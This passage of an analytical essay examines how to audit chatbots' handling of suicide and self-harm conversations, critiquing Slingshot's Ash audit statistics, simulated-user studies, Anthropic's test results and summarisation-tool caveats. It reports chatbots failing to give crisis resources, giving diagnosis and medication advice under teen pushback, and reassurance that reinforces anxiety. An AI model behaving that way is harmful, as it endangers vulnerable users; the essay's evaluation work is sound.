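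For the audit, the researchers took 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model judge checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash has separate safety software that shows users a banner with crisis resources. If the judge flagged a conversation that this software had missed, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement.

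| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Safety software had also caught | 300 | 156 |
| Psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

In September, a conversation went to review if any of the judge's four checks flagged it. This produced more false flags than the psychologists could review, so in December the researchers required three flags. All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts, and the judge had flagged each at least three times.

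Stamatis and colleagues report that Ash failed to give crisis resources in 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, or 0.38%. This rate makes Ash look safer than it should, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. All 3 failures were among the 80 conversations where the psychologists found a risk that the safety software had missed, which is a failure rate of 3.8%. Nobody checked the remaining 456, which the safety software caught. The failure rate among at-risk conversations that the judge flagged was therefore between 0.6%, if all 456 involved a real risk, and 3.8%, if none did.

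The same figures show that the safety software missed at least 15% of the real cases the judge had flagged. Ash itself gave crisis resources in most of them, which is a good reason to have two independent safeguards.

Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for failures the judge had missed, without knowing how it had classified them. They found 6 that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 others, and Ash had given crisis resources every time. From this, the researchers conclude that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

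Only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so a chatbot that failed half of the people at risk would fail in only 0.5% of all conversations. With only 6 at-risk cases, the true failure rate among people at risk could be as high as 46%. Clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find 300 at-risk ones. If Ash failed in none of those 300, that would show its failure rate among people at risk was below about 1%.

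The share of the judge's flags that are correct also depends on who uses the service. Six of its 11 flags were correct because people come to Ash to discuss their mental health. If suicidal conversations made up 0.15% of the total, only about 15% of the flags from a judge with the same specificity would be correct, even if it caught every suicidal conversation.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and a fifth, who declares no competing interests, received some research funding from it. The company doesn't release the transcripts, for good privacy reasons, so outsiders can't check the psychologists' decisions. To their credit, the researchers counted all three failures against Ash, even though one user later praised the conversation for reducing an urge to self-harm. But their measure of success was generous because, as they point out, a chatbot can give someone a hotline number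 and still treat them badly.

The study also shows how easily a careful paper can expose a user. One person had invented a private code to talk about self-harm, which the safety software missed but Ash interpreted correctly. This is strong evidence that test writers can't anticipate everything real users write. But the paper prints part of the code, and a friend who had seen it might recognise the user. The researchers could have made the same point without the details.

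### Whether simulated users can replace real logs

*Beyond Simulations* doesn't establish how accurate its audit's findings are, because they can't be compared with the results from its test sets. The test sets measured harmful content and direct answers, while the audit measured whether users received crisis resources. Most of the tests also used fixed prompts instead of simulated people who react to what the chatbot says.

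Simulated users protect privacy and also help researchers test causes. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers, based on 983 variations of 106 situations. When the simulated teenager pushed back against an answer, chatbots overstepped limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse 10 to 12 percentage points more often. Without special instructions about teenagers, more than 80% of the chatbots got worse in this way. Real logs could show that pushback and failure occur together, but teenagers who argue may differ from those who don't, and simulation removes that doubt.

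Testing chatbots with invented users can also reveal harm in responses that look kind, which a test for forbidden content alone would miss. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) paired nine chatbots with 30 invented users, each with a psychiatric vulnerability. Risk was highest when ordinary support reinforced the user's problem, as might happen if a chatbot kept reassuring someone whose anxiety made them constantly seek reassurance.

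But simulated people don't behave enough like real ones. In customer service tests, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated users too wordy, polite and cooperative. AI agents completed 64% of tasks with real people and up to 78% with simulated ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that success rates on retail tasks shifted by as much as 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users worked worst as substitutes for speakers of African American and Indian English. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that all 24 simulators it tested on coding and writing behaved very differently from real people.

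None of these three studies involved people in crisis, but the faults they found could easily matter more in conversations with such people. A chatbot has a much easier job with a simulated user who volunteers every fact than with someone who types "never mind" and leaves.

Anthropic's results for its late-2025 models show how much the choice of test matters. The table gives the share of responses about suicide and self-harm that were appropriate.

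| Model | Single invented messages | Longer test conversations | Continuing real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

An auditor who used only single messages would have thought the three models were almost equally safe. Users had sent the real conversations to Anthropic as feedback, and older models had already responded badly in some of them. These conversations therefore test whether a model can recover from a bad start, and the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

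Test accounts have a similar weakness, because they lack a real user's history. In October 2026, Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that no parent's account received an alert when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media, which published the research, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that the only accounts to trigger alerts contained weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help settle the disagreement by measuring how often and how quickly real teenagers' disclosures led to an alert.

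Simulation is useful before release, but deployers still need real logs to learn how often a failure happens and to find failures that nobody thought to simulate.

### Anthropic's guidance on its own tool

Model-written summaries of real logs avoid the problem of invented users, but they introduce their own errors. Anthropic has published advice on interpreting results from Anthropic Insights.

When a researcher asks Claude the same question about every conversation, Claude answers even if the conversation contains nothing relevant. Anthropic's example is a question about users' attitudes to running. Claude might decide that someone who wanted a book recommendation dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. In a crisis audit, if the question were "How did the chatbot fail this user?", Claude would report a failure in every conversation, including those the chatbot handled well. Anthropic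 advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first.

The tool also tends to exaggerate harm. Its instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor. For example, it may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" or agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". A cluster's name may then reflect its worst conversations rather than its typical ones. Anthropic strongly advises against using cluster descriptions to measure how common a harm is.

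This bias helps an auditor find problems to investigate, but it would mislead one who wanted to know whether the chatbot was getting safer. A newer model might describe the same conversations more harshly, which would make the chatbot seem to have got worse.

In Anthropic's original checks, which covered only conversation topics, cluster descriptions failed to fit about 3% of conversations. A crisis audit most needs the tool's judgements of users' emotions and Claude's behaviour, but nobody had validated those judgements, and Anthropic tells researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for them.

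In a study of emotional conversations, Anthropic reported that people usually sounded more positive as the conversations went on, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. The conclusion depends on a model's judgement of emotion. Even if that judgement is right, people may sound more cheerful because they are saying thank you and goodbye.

Cluster sizes are unreliable because running the tool twice on the same data produces different clusters. The tool also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If a user asked for a lesson on fractions and then mentioned that her husband had hurt her, the tool might file the whole conversation under teaching. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by counting fixed categories, and using clusters only to understand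 what those categories contain.

Outside researchers in the 2026 pilot first tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset with more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic. Anthropic found that some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made that impractical for the outside researchers.

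Anthropic admits that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. A deployer could solve much of this problem by having a small, authorised team read a few hundred real conversations and answer the same questions about them as Claude. The team would publish only how often it agreed with Claude on each question. Outside researchers could then discard the questions with low agreement without seeing any of the conversations.

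### What each privacy protection hides

Redaction can make a failure impossible to recognise. Suppose reviewers read 400 redacted conversations and find 70 clear failures, but in 60 others the redaction has removed a detail they needed, such as a disability or the date of an earlier crisis. If they count those 60 as good responses, they will report a failure rate of 17.5%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 17.5% to 32.5%. Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "can't tell", and the deployer should publish the range. If the range is too wide, a smaller team could read the unclear cases with the details restored.

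Slingshot's audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research. The researchers acknowledge that these users may differ from others in how distressed or trusting they are, which is a common weakness of opt-in samples. Reading more conversations from the same volunteers would make the estimate more precise but not more representative.

Dropping small clusters can hide a failure that is common enough to publish. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 90 conversations in the same way, and the minimum cluster size is 50. If Claude describes the failure in three different ways, the tool may sort the conversations into three clusters of 30, all below the minimum. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small, but the merged cluster's broader description could leave out the failure. Deployers should report how many conversations they dropped or merged, and count known dangers with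 fixed categories so that differences in wording don't affect the count.

Looking at conversations one at a time hides changes in a person's life. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to sleep better. Two weeks later he asks for help cancelling a trip with friends, and two weeks after that he mentions that he no longer talks to anyone else. In the sixth week he asks who could take over his lease. The chatbot answers sensibly each time, so an auditor who saw only one of these conversations would probably pass it, although together they show a man withdrawing from his life.

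A random sample will almost never show this. If he has 30 conversations in those six weeks and the auditor samples one in 400, the sample has about a 7% chance of including any of them and a 0.3% chance of including two or more. Even if it included two, the auditor wouldn't know they came from the same man.

OpenAI warns that a later conversation can look harmless without the earlier ones. It reports that its May 2026 updates to its live safeguards improved safe responses by 39% in tests where signs of suicide or self-harm emerged across several conversations. An auditor who cannot see the earlier conversations is likely to miss the same danger.

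A decline in the chatbot's own replies can be just as hard to see. Judd (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite people to keep talking as they showed more signs of suicide risk. Any one of its replies might look acceptable even while the person felt the model withdrawing.

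Reviewing a conversation in isolation can also make a chatbot look worse than it was. In one of Slingshot's three failures, Ash recommended a crisis line two conversations later. In another, the user had received crisis resources a week before the failure and received them again three days after it. The researchers knew this only because they could link each person's conversations.

To study change over weeks, a deployer has to sample people instead of conversations. It could choose 500 users at random and have a model follow their conversations for six weeks, recording only whether each person seemed to get worse and whether the chatbot responded. Clinicians would then read some of the histories to check the model. Because linked histories are easier to trace to a person, the deployer should delete them promptly and publish only totals. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study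 partly to prevent such linking, and says it would have to reconsider its privacy assumptions if it supported research that tracks changes over time.

The table compares the main methods on the questions that an audit of sensitive conversations tries to answer.

| Method | How often do people disclose a crisis? | Did the chatbot recognise it? | Was the help suitable? | Did things get worse over weeks? | Can it find unexpected failures? |
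|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading raw logs | Only with a very large sample | Yes | Yes, though experts disagree | Yes, if each person's conversations are linked | Yes |
| Reading redacted logs | Only with a very large sample | Usually | Sometimes, if the important details remain | Rarely, since dates and links are often missing | Yes |
| Model-written clusters | No | Only after people check the model's judgements | No, but they suggest what to investigate | No | Yes, if the failure is common |
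| Differentially private counts | Yes, once people have measured the software's errors | Yes, with the same check | Only for simple tests, such as whether the chatbot gave a warning | Yes, if software follows each person before counting | No |
| Simulated users | No | Yes, for invented disclosures | Yes, for invented situations | Only for invented histories | Sometimes |
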